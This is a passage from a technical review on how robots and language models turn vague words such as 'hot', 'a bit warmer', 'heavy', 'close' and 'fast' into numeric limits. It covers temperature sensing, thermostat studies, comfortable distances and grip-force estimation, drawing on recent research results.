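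Entering the right emissivity helps, but at an emissivity of 0.1 a small error in the setting still has a large effect. A patch of matt tape or a contact sensor gives a better reading. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier robot by Im and colleagues that took a rough temperature with an infrared camera, then measured the surface by touch with a sensor in its gripper. CENELEC asks for contact thermometers accurate to 1 °C up to 50 °C and to 2 °C above that. A robot with no temperature sensor can only use clues such as steam or a hob that is switched on, so it should ask or treat the object as hot.

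Recent robots that respond to "warm" and "hot" mostly learn which of several objects is hotter. Son and colleagues trained a VLA policy to fetch a cup of warm water, among other tasks. Their warm cups were at 28 to 32 °C, slightly cooler than the 33 °C skin in the example above, so a person might not call them warm. They converted the thermal image to colours on a scale from 20 to 35 °C, so a handle at 40 °C and one at 200 °C get the same colour unless the software handles higher values separately. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used bottles at about 60 °C for "hot" and about 20 °C for "cold". They didn't calibrate the camera for exact temperatures, and they note that differences in emissivity can hide the contrast completely. Both designs can pick out the hotter object, but neither gives the robot a temperature limit for handing an object to someone.

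*Thermo-VLA* (2026) makes a related criticism of false-colour images, saying that a network built for ordinary photographs processes them and that the temperature information is poorly connected to the robot's actions. Models that answer questions about thermal images have also had trouble with exact temperatures. In *ThermEval* (2026), two of the larger open models were off by more than 3.5 °C on average when estimating the temperature at marked points, compared with 2.73 °C for people. Some smaller models occasionally ignored the image and answered 37 °C, normal body temperature. One large model estimated the temperature of whole regions better than people did, with an average error of 1.51 °C. Newer models may do better, but 3.5 °C is a serious error near a burn limit. By the Arrhenius equation, skin that can withstand 12 minutes at 50 °C can withstand only about one minute at 53.5 °C.

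### Thermostats

Language models can operate thermostats, but there is little evidence on whether they choose the right temperature. In one example, *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) counts 22 °C as the correct response to "make it a bit warmer" when the room is at 21 °C. Two small language models chose 22 °C, a still smaller one chose 24 °C, and the paper's own system, Trail, chose 26 °C.

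Trail's method probably explains the error. When a request contains no number, the system first picks from evenly spaced values across the thermostat's whole range, here 16 to 30 °C, and then narrows the choice. The result for "a bit warmer" can therefore be far from the current temperature. For "2 degrees cooler", however, ordinary code subtracts 2 from the current reading. Trail was right on 99.5% of requests that changed a setting by a stated amount. A designer could handle "a bit warmer" the same way by having the model choose the size of the change and code add it to the current reading.

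Across all devices, Trail's accuracy fell from 99.4% on fully specified commands to 70.3% on requests that stated only a goal. The lower figure is hard to interpret because Masood and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite explicit commands as vaguer ones but kept the original answers. If a command to set the bedroom to 20 °C became "make the master bedroom cooler", 20 °C would still be the only answer counted as correct, although no listener could work that out.

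*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) scores vague requests more generously. Its system passed 86.7% of tests on indirect commands, a category that includes "The room is too hot", but a pass meant only that another language model judged the action appropriate. The score shows that the system usually picks a sensible device, but doesn't show whether it picks a sensible temperature. Its memory for users' preferences also stores only whether devices are on or off. When Masood and colleagues rebuilt this system and required exact answers, it scored 20.3% on their goal-only requests. The two tests used different requests and models, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap.

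People's ratings are closer to what calibration needs. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026), users made requests such as "Help me cool off" and rated the result. The newest system averaged 5.95 out of 7 for including all the necessary device commands, while two older systems averaged 3.68 and 2.47. These averages also cover requests about lighting and noise, so they don't show how well the newest system chose a temperature.

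*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a real building. Workers in a Japanese office rated their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and GPT-4 used the ratings and sensor data to choose heating settings every two hours. The researchers gave GPT-4 an allowed range, such as 18 to 26 °C, took the most common of ten answers and had people check each setting. Compared with a fixed 23 °C, electricity use fell by up to 48% and comfort scores improved by up to 26%. The precautions were sensible, because in an early trial with imaginary rooms and a target of 22 °C, GPT-4 cooled a room at 19 °C harder than one at 23 °C. But the office workers gave numerical ratings, so the experiment didn't test phrases like "it's too hot in here".

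There is little evidence from other buildings. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found 15 papers on using language models to control heating and cooling, 12 of which used only simulations. The only two pilots in real buildings came from the office project. None of the seven papers on comfort and communication with occupants included a pilot.

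### Hobs and ovens

"Medium heat" on a hob usually refers to a power setting, not a temperature. At the same setting, a pan of water stays at or below about 100 °C until it boils dry, while an empty pan can get much hotter. *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition* (2024) treats stove heat as a set of named levels. The robot can follow a recipe this way, but it can't determine how hot the food is from the level alone.

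Stating a temperature in the instruction removes this problem. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of simulated and physical skills tests for robots, includes a task to heat a pot to 80 °C and then switch to "keep warm" within two to four seconds, depending on the difficulty. This tests whether the robot can act on a temperature that someone has already chosen.

Language models can also give poor advice on checking the heat. *VIGiA* (2026), a study of cooking assistants, includes an answer from a general-purpose model that recommends holding the tip of the tongue close to the pan and says the heat is probably medium if it feels warm but not uncomfortable. The study counts this answer as adequate, so such ratings are a poor guide to safety or temperature. There seems to be no published test of the pan or oven temperatures that result when a language model interprets phrases like "medium heat".

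### From the phrase to a limit

Suppose someone tells a robot, "Hand me that pan unless it's too hot." The pan has a bare steel handle. An engineer could set up the decision as follows:

1. Identify the purpose. The person will hold the handle, perhaps for a minute while carrying the pan to the table.
2. Choose the quantity. Here it is the surface temperature where the hand will go, together with the material and the contact time. The temperature of the food doesn't matter for this purpose.
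3. Choose the sensor. The handle is shiny, so the robot should use a contact probe and not rely on its infrared camera.
4. Set the limit. The burn threshold for bare metal is 51 °C for one minute. Subtracting 2 °C for sensor error gives 49 °C, which is still only a limit for avoiding burns. A comfortable handle needs to be cooler, and tests with users can establish how much.
5. Measure again just before letting go, because heat from the base of the pan may still be spreading into the handle.

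If the person instead asks whether the soup in the pan is too hot to eat, the robot needs a probe in the soup and a different limit.

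## Deciding whose scale "heavy", "close" and "fast" use

A steel gripper can hold a pan that would burn a hand, so "too hot" in the last example depends on the person's skin. Whose body sets the scale is often less obvious for "heavy", "close" and "fast". A human-relative reading bases the scale on a person's body, strength or comfort, while a robot-relative reading uses the robot's own reach, payload (the most it can carry) or speed range.

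The two readings can conflict for all three words. The examples below assume an arm bolted to a table, with a payload of 3 kg, a reach of 85 cm and a top hand speed of 2 m/s.

| Instruction | Human-relative reading | Robot-relative reading | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Move the box unless it's heavy" | hard for an adult to lift | over 3 kg | A 6 kg box is light for many adults, but the arm can't lift it. |
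| "Pick up the cup if it's close" | a step or two away | within 85 cm | A cup 90 cm away is close for someone who can walk, but the arm can't reach it. |
| "Don't go fast" | calm enough for the person nearby | well below top speed | At 20% of its top speed, the arm moves at 40 cm/s, which may still alarm the person beside it. |

An arm that interprets "heavy" on the human scale will probably just fail to lift the box, but an arm that interprets "fast" on its own scale can hurt someone. At 40 cm/s, the 10 kg arm from the earlier bump example would hit a free hand with a peak force of about 82 N and a trapped one with about 346 N, which is over the 280 N industrial limit.

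### Judging by one's own body

People judge many physical properties in proportion to their own bodies. The psychologist James Gibson called the actions that an environment offers a particular animal "affordances", and later researchers measured them. Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, a study from 1984, varied the height of stairs relative to people's legs. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes, short and tall people judged which steps they could climb. Tall people accepted higher steps, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided step height by leg length. Both groups judged a step climbable when:

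step height / leg length < 0.88

The highest step a person can climb is about 70 cm for someone with 80 cm legs and about 84 cm for someone with 95 cm legs. Warren also derived this limit from the way the leg folds, as total leg length plus upper leg minus lower leg. With 35 cm above the knee and 45 cm below it, that gives 80 + 35 − 45 = 70 cm. People prefer much lower steps, at a height Warren predicted from the energy that climbing takes, so "possible" and "comfortable" have different values for the same body.

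The ratio also depends on what people are doing. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes an experiment in which people began to turn their shoulders when a gap was narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width, whatever their size. When they only judged whether they could walk straight through, the ratio was 1.16. A person with 45 cm shoulders would say that a 55 cm gap was wide enough, then turn slightly on the way through it. An engineer who collects thresholds by questionnaire could get different values from one who watches people move.

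A person's limits depend on strength and flexibility as well as body size. Older adults lose leg strength and flexibility, so leg length alone predicts their limit less well. People also have to recalibrate when their bodies change, such as when they put on a backpack. A robot has to do the same when it picks up a tray, which makes it wider, or when an engineer fits a heavier gripper, which reduces how much it can carry.

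The conflicts in the table are easier to see as ratios. The cup is at 1.06 times the arm's reach and the box weighs twice the arm's payload, so both are beyond its limits. The arm moves at only 0.2 of its maximum speed, but that is four times the speed of the fastest stroke that people tend to find pleasant on their skin.

### Comfortable distances

The person's scale for "close" includes comfort as well as reach. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (up to about 45 cm), personal (up to 1.2 m), social (up to about 3.5 m) and public (anything further). *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* reports that later studies broadly support the zones but find significant cultural differences.

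Robot designers often borrow figures from Hall's study of distances between people. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) objects that the zones around robots differ from those around people and that distance is only one cause of discomfort. *SensHRPS* (2025) adds that people often want more space from taller or more human-like robots, which makes it hard to set one comfortable distance.

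*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how a robot's posture affects the distance people find comfortable. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked at 0.4 m/s toward each of 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of what felt comfortable. The robot held its arms down or stretched them forward by 25, 35 or 45 cm. With its arms fully extended, people stopped it about 31 to 36 cm further away than with its arms down. That is less than the 45 cm the arms added, so the robot's hands stopped 9 to 14 cm closer to the person than its body did with the arms down.

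Gao and colleagues then estimated how far away the robot must stay for no more than 20% of people to want to stop it. This distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending on the position of the robot's arms. A robot that has to come within 1.10 m could meet the 20% limit if it folded its arms first, but not if they were fully extended. The participants were mostly young adults from a university community. A larger robot might need to stay farther away.

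The distance people find comfortable also depends on the robot's speed. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, found that people felt less comfortable when a robot passed faster or closer. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* reports that, in one set of crowd recordings, the smallest gap between robot and pedestrian grew by about 39 cm for each extra 1 m/s of robot speed. In dense crowds it grew by only 20 cm, probably because people had less room to move away. These were all mobile robots, so the figures don't apply directly to an arm reaching across a table, but they suggest that an engineer should set "close" and "fast" together.

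A robot should measure distance with a depth sensor rather than rely on a small vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) asked three such models to sort 1,243 robot-camera images into four danger levels modelled on Hall's zones. All three did about as well as chance. The largest had only 4 billion parameters, and leading models may do much better.

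### "Near" and "little" in earlier service robots

Roboticists worked on words like "heavy", "close" and "fast" long before they had large language models. *A Review of Service Robots Coping With Uncertain Information in Natural Language Instructions* (Muthugala and Jayasekara, 2018) covers robots that adjusted the meaning of "near" and "little" to the room and the user. The main tool was fuzzy logic, in which a value fits a word to a degree between 0 and 1.

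An engineer might decide that "a little" in "move forward a little" fits best at 10% of the free floor ahead of the robot and stops fitting at zero and at 20%. With 6 m free, the degree of fit rises from 0 at the robot's current position to 1 at 60 cm, then falls back to 0 at 1.2 m. With 2 m free, it peaks at 20 cm and falls back to 0 at 40 cm. The robot moves by the best-fitting distance, so the same command moves it 60 cm in the first case and 20 cm in the second. If the user keeps asking for more, the software can shift the peak to a longer distance.

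(The percentages here are made up. A real system would also need them from somewhere, and fuzzy logic doesn't supply them.)

It makes sense for a robot to scale "move forward a little" to the size of the room, but it could be a mistake to scale "come near me" the same way. Gao and colleagues ran their experiment in two rooms, 2.5 m and 5 m wide. Room size affected how comfortable people felt, but it made no detectable difference to where they stopped the robot.

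### Do language models assume a human body?

Most text is written by people about things that people lift, reach and walk past. A model trained on it could easily learn that a 6 kg box is light, even though a robot with a 3 kg payload can't lift it. This argument is plausible, and experimental evidence supports part of it.

In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people which of 24 everyday objects allowed each of 14 actions, such as grasping or sitting. The answers changed abruptly between objects averaging 77 cm and objects averaging 146 cm. People mostly chose hand actions for the smaller objects and whole-body actions for the larger ones. When other participants imagined being as small as a cat, the change occurred at a smaller object size. It seemed to occur at a larger size for people who imagined being as large as an elephant, though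 the evidence for that was weaker.

The researchers then gave the same task to language models, using words in place of pictures. GPT-4 showed a break at the same object size as people did, though the break was smaller. The result for GPT-3.5 was borderline, and two older, smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no clear break. So text alone can give a model something like a human sense of size. Feng and colleagues warn that this could cause problems for robots that aren't human-sized. But they didn't ask the models to imagine another body, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the human scale is to override.

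Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) came closer to testing that in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 short descriptions of robots and images of objects, and asked what each robot could do with the objects. For a humanoid robot, the models often suggested human actions such as throwing a ball. This is weak evidence of bias, because the prompt said the robot had the same capabilities as a human. For six robots with other bodies, such as a cylinder that could only push, the models made far fewer such suggestions.

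A description of the body therefore helps, but the models didn't always account for the body's limits. One robot could lift only objects that it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude often listed objects lying on the ground as liftable. Overall, though, the models more often missed something a robot could do than credited it with something it couldn't. If they used human abilities for every robot, the opposite error should have been more common.

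The evidence from vision is also mixed. *ENACT* (2025) found that vision-language models did worse with camera views unlike human sight, but changing the colour of the robot's body, even to a human skin tone, made no significant difference. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that people labelling training data mark where to grasp an object with a human hand in mind, and a two-fingered gripper may be able to use only some of those places.

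None of these experiments asked a model for the threshold of "heavy" or "close". They support giving the model a description of the robot's body, but they also show that a description doesn't guarantee a feasible answer.

### Teaching a model what its robot can reach

In *PhysVLM*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model a picture of its robot's reach. Their software tries many combinations of joint angles, calculates where each one puts the hand, and stores those positions as a grid of small cubes. When the robot looks at a table, a depth camera gives the position of each visible point, and the software greys out any point in the depth image that falls outside the grid and is therefore beyond reach. The model receives this map along with the ordinary image and the instruction, so it doesn't have to work out reach from joint lengths.

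The researchers tested the model on planning real tasks such as putting one object into another. When some objects were out of reach, a correct plan had to include moving closer first.

| Model | Success, all objects in reach | Success, some out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 35.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 73.6% | 32.1% |
| PhysVLM | 69.2% | 48.4% |

PhysVLM was slightly worse than the general models when reach didn't matter and clearly better when it did, though it still failed about half the time. The general models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. On a separate set of questions about reach, PhysVLM scored 71.0% and GPT-4o 57.0%. Giving GPT-4o the same map raised its score to only 61.3%, so most of PhysVLM's advantage presumably came from training on such maps.

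Training matters even when the robot's size is a single number. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *OmniEVA*, told a planning model the length of its arm and trained it with this reward for each plan:

reward = task score × (λ × feasible + 1 − λ)

The task score runs from 0 to 1. "Feasible" is 1 if a simulated robot can carry out the plan and 0 if it can't. Liu and colleagues raised λ from 0 toward 1 during training, so by the end a sensible but impossible plan received almost no reward. Across arms of 72 to 110 cm, the model succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a version that had the same information about arm length but no feasibility reward.

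The success rate fell from 87.2% with a 75 cm arm to 56.4% with the shortest arm, at 72 cm. The training data included the 75 cm arm but nothing shorter. Some tasks may have been impossible with a 72 cm arm, or the model may not have used that length properly. Either way, an engineer should be careful with a robot smaller than any in the training data.

### Leaving feasibility to the robot's software

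In PhysVLM, the software works out which points are in reach before the model receives the map, so ordinary code could read the answer to a yes-or-no question about reach from the grid.

In *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026), GPT-5 mini chooses the object, the destination, a preferred direction of approach and anything to avoid. A checking step rejects any plan that contains coordinates, gripper widths or other measurements. Conventional software then uses the robot's dimensions and the depth camera to work out whether the robot can reach and grip the object. If the attempt fails, the model receives a description in words of what went wrong and can propose another plan.

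The system completed 37 of 40 simulated tasks, compared with 4 of 40 for a simpler version. The simpler version had the same hardware checks and lacked only a second model that helped to identify objects and confirm results. The difference therefore shows the value of that second model and does not measure how much the hardware checks helped. The design is still a sensible way to avoid using a human idea of "close" to judge whether an arm can reach a cup.

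Whether a load is "heavy" can also depend on the robots carrying it. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) limits the weight assigned to each robot and lets robots share a load. A 6 kg box could then be too heavy for an arm with a 3 kg limit but just light enough for two such arms, if they split the weight evenly.

Hardware checks are less useful for "gently" or "not too fast". The robot's specifications list the highest speed its motors allow, but not the speed that feels calm to someone sitting beside it. Tankersley and colleagues' planner also has no field for force or speed, so an engineer would have to add one and decide who may fill it in.

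### Which scale to use

For most instructions, the robot should use its own scale if the word concerns what it can do, and a person's scale if the word concerns the effect on that person. If the word concerns both, the robot has to satisfy both scales.

For weight and speed, satisfying both the robot's limit and the person's means using the lower one. Suppose someone says, "Hand me anything on the shelf that isn't too heavy." If the robot can lift 3 kg but the person can comfortably hold only 1 kg, the limit is 1 kg. The limit has to suit the particular person, since even a 1 kg pan could be too heavy for someone with a sprained wrist. A request to move "as fast as you can" doesn't remove the speed limit that protects someone nearby. The robot's own speed limit is enough only while the room is empty.

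Distance is harder because there may be no value that satisfies both limits. The robot must be close enough to reach the person's hand but far enough away for the person to be comfortable, and its arm may be too short for both. It could fold its arms while approaching, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but it has to extend one to hand over a cup. A person who has just asked for the cup will probably let the robot come closer than the volunteers did, because the volunteers had asked for nothing. The robot can stop at the comfortable distance and offer to come closer. A limit that prevents injury should stay in place even if the person agrees.

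Sometimes a word like "heavy" only identifies an object. In "bring me the heavy box", it distinguishes one box from the others, so the comparison class is the boxes in the room. The robot should first find the heaviest box, then check that its weight is within the robot's payload limit. If it instead looked for boxes over a fixed threshold, such as 3 kg, it might find none or several.

The limit can also come from something other than the robot or the person. "Don't put anything too heavy on that shelf" depends on what the shelf can hold, and "Don't put the cup too close to the edge of the table" depends on the cup and the table. The robot's payload limits what it can carry to the shelf, but doesn't determine whether the shelf will break.

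If someone asks, "Is that box too heavy?", the robot may not know who will lift it. It can avoid guessing by giving the weight and its own limit: "It's 6 kg, and I can lift 3." The person can then decide whether to carry it.

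## Asking a language model for a starting number

Once an engineer has chosen the quantity and the scale, the robot still needs a first number. Most research on getting one from a language model concerns grip force, the force with which the fingers squeeze an object. Researchers have tried three methods:

- Ask for the force. The model sees the object or reads a description of it, and answers in newtons.
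- Ask for physical properties. The model estimates how heavy and how slippery the object is, and a formula turns these estimates into a force.
- Show measured examples. The model sees similar objects along with the forces that lifted them, then estimates the force for the new one.

The usual target is the minimum grasp force, the smallest grip force that lifts an object without slipping.

### The friction formula

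When two flat fingers pinch an object and lift it, only friction keeps it from sliding out. In the simplest account, Coulomb's, the most friction the fingers can supply is the grip force F times the coefficient of friction μ, which is low for slippery surfaces. The object stays in the grip if this is at least its weight, so:

F_min = mg / μ

Here mg is the object's weight in newtons. A 200-gram cup weighs 1.96 N, and with μ = 0.5 it needs a grip of 3.9 N.

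That figure is the combined force of both fingers. *PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula mg / (2μ), which gives the force of each finger, here 1.96 N. The two versions agree, but an engineer who confuses them will set the grip force to twice or half what was intended.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ViTacPhys* that the friction coefficient describes a pair of surfaces. To measure it, they put each object on a board coated with silicone, like their touch sensors, and tilted the board until the object started to slide. The coefficient is the tangent of the board's angle at that point, so an object that starts to slide at 31° has a coefficient of 0.6. It therefore makes little sense to ask a model for "the friction coefficient of cardboard" without saying what the robot's fingers are made of.

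The formula also assumes a slow lift. If the hand accelerates upward at 2 m/s², the grip has to be about 20% stronger.

### Guessing the properties first

Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, were early users of this formula with a language model. They gave GPT-4 a short description, such as "empty paper cup", and had it estimate the object's mass, coefficient of friction and stiffness. The robot then worked as follows:

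1. It set its fingers to the object's width, which it had measured with a depth camera.
2. It closed them by a small step and raised its output force by a tenth of the estimated stiffness times that step.
3. It repeated this until the contact force exceeded mg / μ.

The researchers tested ten grasps on each of 12 delicate or easily deformed objects, from a 0.8 g paper airplane to a 900 g bag of rice. A grasp failed if the object slipped or suffered a particular kind of damage, such as a raspberry leaking juice.

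| How the robot set its grip | Successful grasps out of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 estimates properties, formula gives the force | 96 (80%) |
| GPT-4 gives the force directly | 84 (70%) |
| Start at 0.5 N and tighten when the object slips | 66 (55%) |
| Squeeze to 2 N | 39 (32.5%) |
| Squeeze to 10 N | 38 (31.7%) |
| Squeeze as hard as possible (16 N) | 34 (28.3%) |

Both ways of using GPT-4 clearly improved on a fixed force, since no fixed force suited both the raspberry and the avocado. The evidence that the formula works better than a direct answer is weaker. The difference is 12 grasps, and a simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

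GPT-4's mass estimates changed sensibly with the wording. It estimated 10 g for an empty paper cup and 250 g for a paper cup filled with water, which raised the target force from 0.25 N to about 4 N. The real masses were 3.6 g and 106 g, but all 20 grasps of the two cups succeeded.

On average, GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5, but sometimes a second error mostly offset the first. For a 56 g mandarin, it guessed a mass of 150 g and a friction coefficient of 0.8, where the researchers had assumed 0.33. The formula therefore gave 1.84 N, close to their reference value of 1.65 N.

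The overestimates also seem to have acted as a safety margin. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-3.5, on comparisons between objects and prompted it to make such comparisons before answering. It overestimated mass by an average factor of only 1.35, but its success rate on the 12 objects was 75%, lower than GPT-4's 80%. The more accurate estimates led to weaker grips, and the hard taco shell and the bag of noodles slipped more often. Accuracy helped more with unusual objects. For a 92 g wet sponge, GPT-4 estimated 20 g with the original prompt and 200 g with the comparison prompt, and neither estimate produced a good grasp. The trained model estimated 75 g and succeeded nine times out of ten.

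The researchers computed the minimum forces instead of measuring them, which weakens the study as a guide to calibration. They used the same formula, with a coefficient of 0.33 for every object. For the bag of rice this gives 26.5 N, yet the gripper lifted it twice at its maximum of 16 N, so the real coefficient must have been at least 0.55 in those grasps. The gripper's force readings were also estimates, based on the current in its motors. In tests on another gripper, *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) found that such estimates often showed substantial force when the true force was near zero. A robot with that fault would stop closing too early and squeeze less than its target. So the success rates show that the whole system worked, but not how close GPT-4's numbers were to the forces the objects needed.

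### Showing the model past grasps

Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Exp-Force*, did measure the minimum forces, for 129 objects. Most came from a grocery store or a standard set of test objects, and they ranged from fragile, light items to a power drill. The gripper had two soft fingers that bend around whatever they hold, with sensors for force and slip. It measured each object like this:

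1. Squeeze with 0.25 N and start lifting at 0.5 cm/s.
2. Each time the object slips, close the fingers by about 2 mm.
3. After 5 cm, which takes ten seconds, record the force.
4. Do this three times, take the middle value and round it up to the next 0.25 N.

The force readings had a typical error of about 0.2 N. For 20 objects, a person operating the robot by remote control confirmed that weaker grips failed. The automatic method didn't work for ten objects, including the drill and a lotion bottle, so the researchers found those forces by remote control. Collecting the data took about an hour of robot time.

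To estimate the force for a new object, the system takes one photo from the robot's wrist. A vision-language model describes the features that matter for gripping, such as size, rigidity and surface. A second network turns the photo and the description into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the software finds the stored objects whose lists are most similar. The vision-language model then receives the new photo and about six or seven past grasps, each with the object's name, mass, description and photo and the measured force, and outputs a force estimate in newtons.

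Shang and colleagues tested every object while leaving it out of the stored examples. The table gives the average error.

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 N | 0.56 N |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.14 N | 0.46 N |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.52 N | 0.43 N |

Examples cut Gemini-3.1-Pro's error by 72%. Most of the improvement came from the first five to ten, and adding more helped little. Randomly chosen examples gave larger errors than relevant ones with all three models. The models also did better than an average of the forces in the retrieved examples, so they were adjusting for differences between the objects.

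Much of the accuracy still comes from the measurements. Two small networks, trained on the same data on top of standard image or image-and-text encoders, had average errors of 0.50 and 0.51 N. That is better than GPT-5.2 with examples and only 0.07 N worse than Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose error varied by 0.13 N between parts of the test. The comparison slightly favors the networks, because the researchers reported the best of 512 settings for each. An engineer who has an hour of measured grasps can probably do well with either approach, but would not have to train the language model.

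### How the cracker box got crushed

One of the objects was an opened box of Cheez-It crackers weighing 236 g. Without examples, the model went wrong in several steps:

1. It recognised the box correctly.
2. It guessed a coefficient of friction of about 0.6, which a photo can't show.
3. It applied the rigid-body formula. The box weighs 2.3 N, and 2.3 / 0.6 is about 3.9 N.
4. It asked for 5.5 N. Shang and colleagues don't explain the extra 1.6 N. It could be a safety margin, or the model may have assumed a fuller, heavier box.
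5. The robot squeezed with 5.5 N and crushed the box.

The requested force was 2.75 times what the robot needed, which was about 2 N. The formula and the guessed coefficient account for a factor of 1.9, so even with the right weight and no margin, the robot would have squeezed nearly twice as hard as necessary. The unexplained addition accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

The formula fails here because it assumes that friction depends only on how hard the surfaces press together, and not on how much of them touches. That is a fair approximation for hard surfaces, which meet only at the tips of tiny bumps. Soft surfaces fill the gaps between the bumps. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, add a term for this:

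μF + τA = mg

A is the contact area and τ is its shear strength, the sideways force each unit of area can hold. For a rounded object, the area grows with the force to the power of ⅔ and shrinks as the materials get stiffer, so halving the combined stiffness of finger and object increases the contact area by about 59%. The reduction in grip force is largest for light, soft objects.

At a grip force of 2 N, a friction coefficient of 0.6 would hold only 1.2 N of the cracker box's weight. Either the real coefficient was much higher, or the other 1.1 N of support came from the larger contact area and the fingers wrapping around the box. The measurements can't separate these causes. Like the cracker box, most of the 129 objects needed less grip force than their own weight. In the simple formula, that would require a coefficient above 1, but the models typically guessed much lower values.

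When given examples, the model compared the crackers to a 612-gram box of muffin mix and a 133-gram box of toothpaste, both made of smooth cardboard. It no longer had to guess a coefficient, and the robot lifted the cracker box without damaging it.

### Examples instead of a description

Every prompt in the main tests described the gripper, including its shape and material, and showed a picture of it from the side. The model that crushed the cracker box therefore used a formula for rigid fingers even though its prompt described the soft ones.

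Shang and colleagues then removed the description but kept the examples. The average error rose by at most 0.034 N across the three models, far less than the force sensor's error. Stating that the fingers were soft was unnecessary because the measured forces already reflected it. If a 612-gram box takes surprisingly little force, the model can apply the same pattern to a 236-gram box without an explanation for it.

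Descriptions can still be useful. The researchers never tested a model with neither a description nor examples, so they didn't measure how much a description helps on its own. A description of the robot's body did help in the earlier tests of which actions a robot could perform at all. For estimating a force in newtons, a few measurements help much more, but they belong to one gripper, and nobody has shown that they would suit another.

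### 150 real grasps

The researchers also tested the numbers on 30 new objects, with five photos of each. They used Gemini-3-Flash because Gemini-3.1-Pro's response times were inconsistent. They compared the model's force estimates for each photo with and without seven examples. A force was insufficient if the robot failed to lift the object or dropped it within a minute. An overestimate was more than three times the measured minimum, or more than 4 N above it. Any other force counted as appropriate.

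| Objects | Appropriate, no examples | Appropriate, with examples | Insufficient, no examples | Insufficient, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 64% | 92% | 4% | 8% |
| Cylinders | 60% | 80% | 8% | 20% |
| Boxes | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fragile, heavier | 56% | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| Fragile, under 100 g | 80% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Odd shapes | 56% | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| All | 63% | 87.3% | 3% | 11.3% |

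With examples, the model's overestimates fell from 34% to 1.3%, and its average error fell from 4.0 N to 0.59 N. A champagne glass needed 1 N, but without examples the model's estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7 N because it treated the glass as slippery.

The more accurate estimates also led to more dropped objects, 17 out of 150 instead of 4. This is expected when estimating a minimum force, because even a slight underestimate lets the object slip. For the heavier fragile objects, the average error with examples was only 0.11 N, yet 16% of the grips were too weak. When the researchers switched on a controller that tightens the grip after a slip, every weak grasp held. A robot without one would need to add a safety margin to the estimated force, and the size of that margin should depend on whether crushing or dropping the object is worse.

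The definition of "appropriate" is also generous. Taken literally, it would include 5.5 N for the cracker box, which is less than three times the 2 N minimum and only 3.5 N above it, even though that force crushed the box. The researchers also didn't try stronger grips on an object that broke at 5 N, and when repeated grasps gave different results, they counted the most common one. These shortcuts are reasonable ways to save time and objects, but 87.3% is not exactly the rate of undamaged objects.

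### How well models judge mass, friction and firmness

Newer tests show which of the formula's inputs a model estimates best. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed about 300 small objects (median mass 80 g) and had models estimate their masses. They scored each estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778, which corresponds to guessing 78 g or 129 g for a 100-gram object. Drawing a box around the object in the image raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.806.

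That is much better than GPT-4's factor of 2.5 two years earlier, though the objects were different and GPT-4 had only a description. Even better models will still make some errors, because an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty.

Friction is harder to estimate. Paul and colleagues compared estimates of the friction coefficient with measurements from 13 real scenes, and GPT-4V, now an old model, was off by 0.209 on average. For the cracker box, using a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.6 in the formula would give 5.8 N, and using 0.8 would give 2.9 N. The network that Paul and colleagues trained to estimate physical properties from a single image halved the average error to 0.102. But it learned its friction values from a table of materials, so it can't allow for a particular robot's fingers either.

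Giving a model video doesn't make its numerical estimates reliable. *QuantiPhy* (2025) asked models for the size, speed or acceleration of moving objects in more than 3,300 examples and found that plausible answers were often numerically wrong. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, looked inside 13 networks, including some that control robots, for information about the force in a video. Most contained information about when a hand or gripper touched something, but even the best network explained at most 17% of the variation in contact force.

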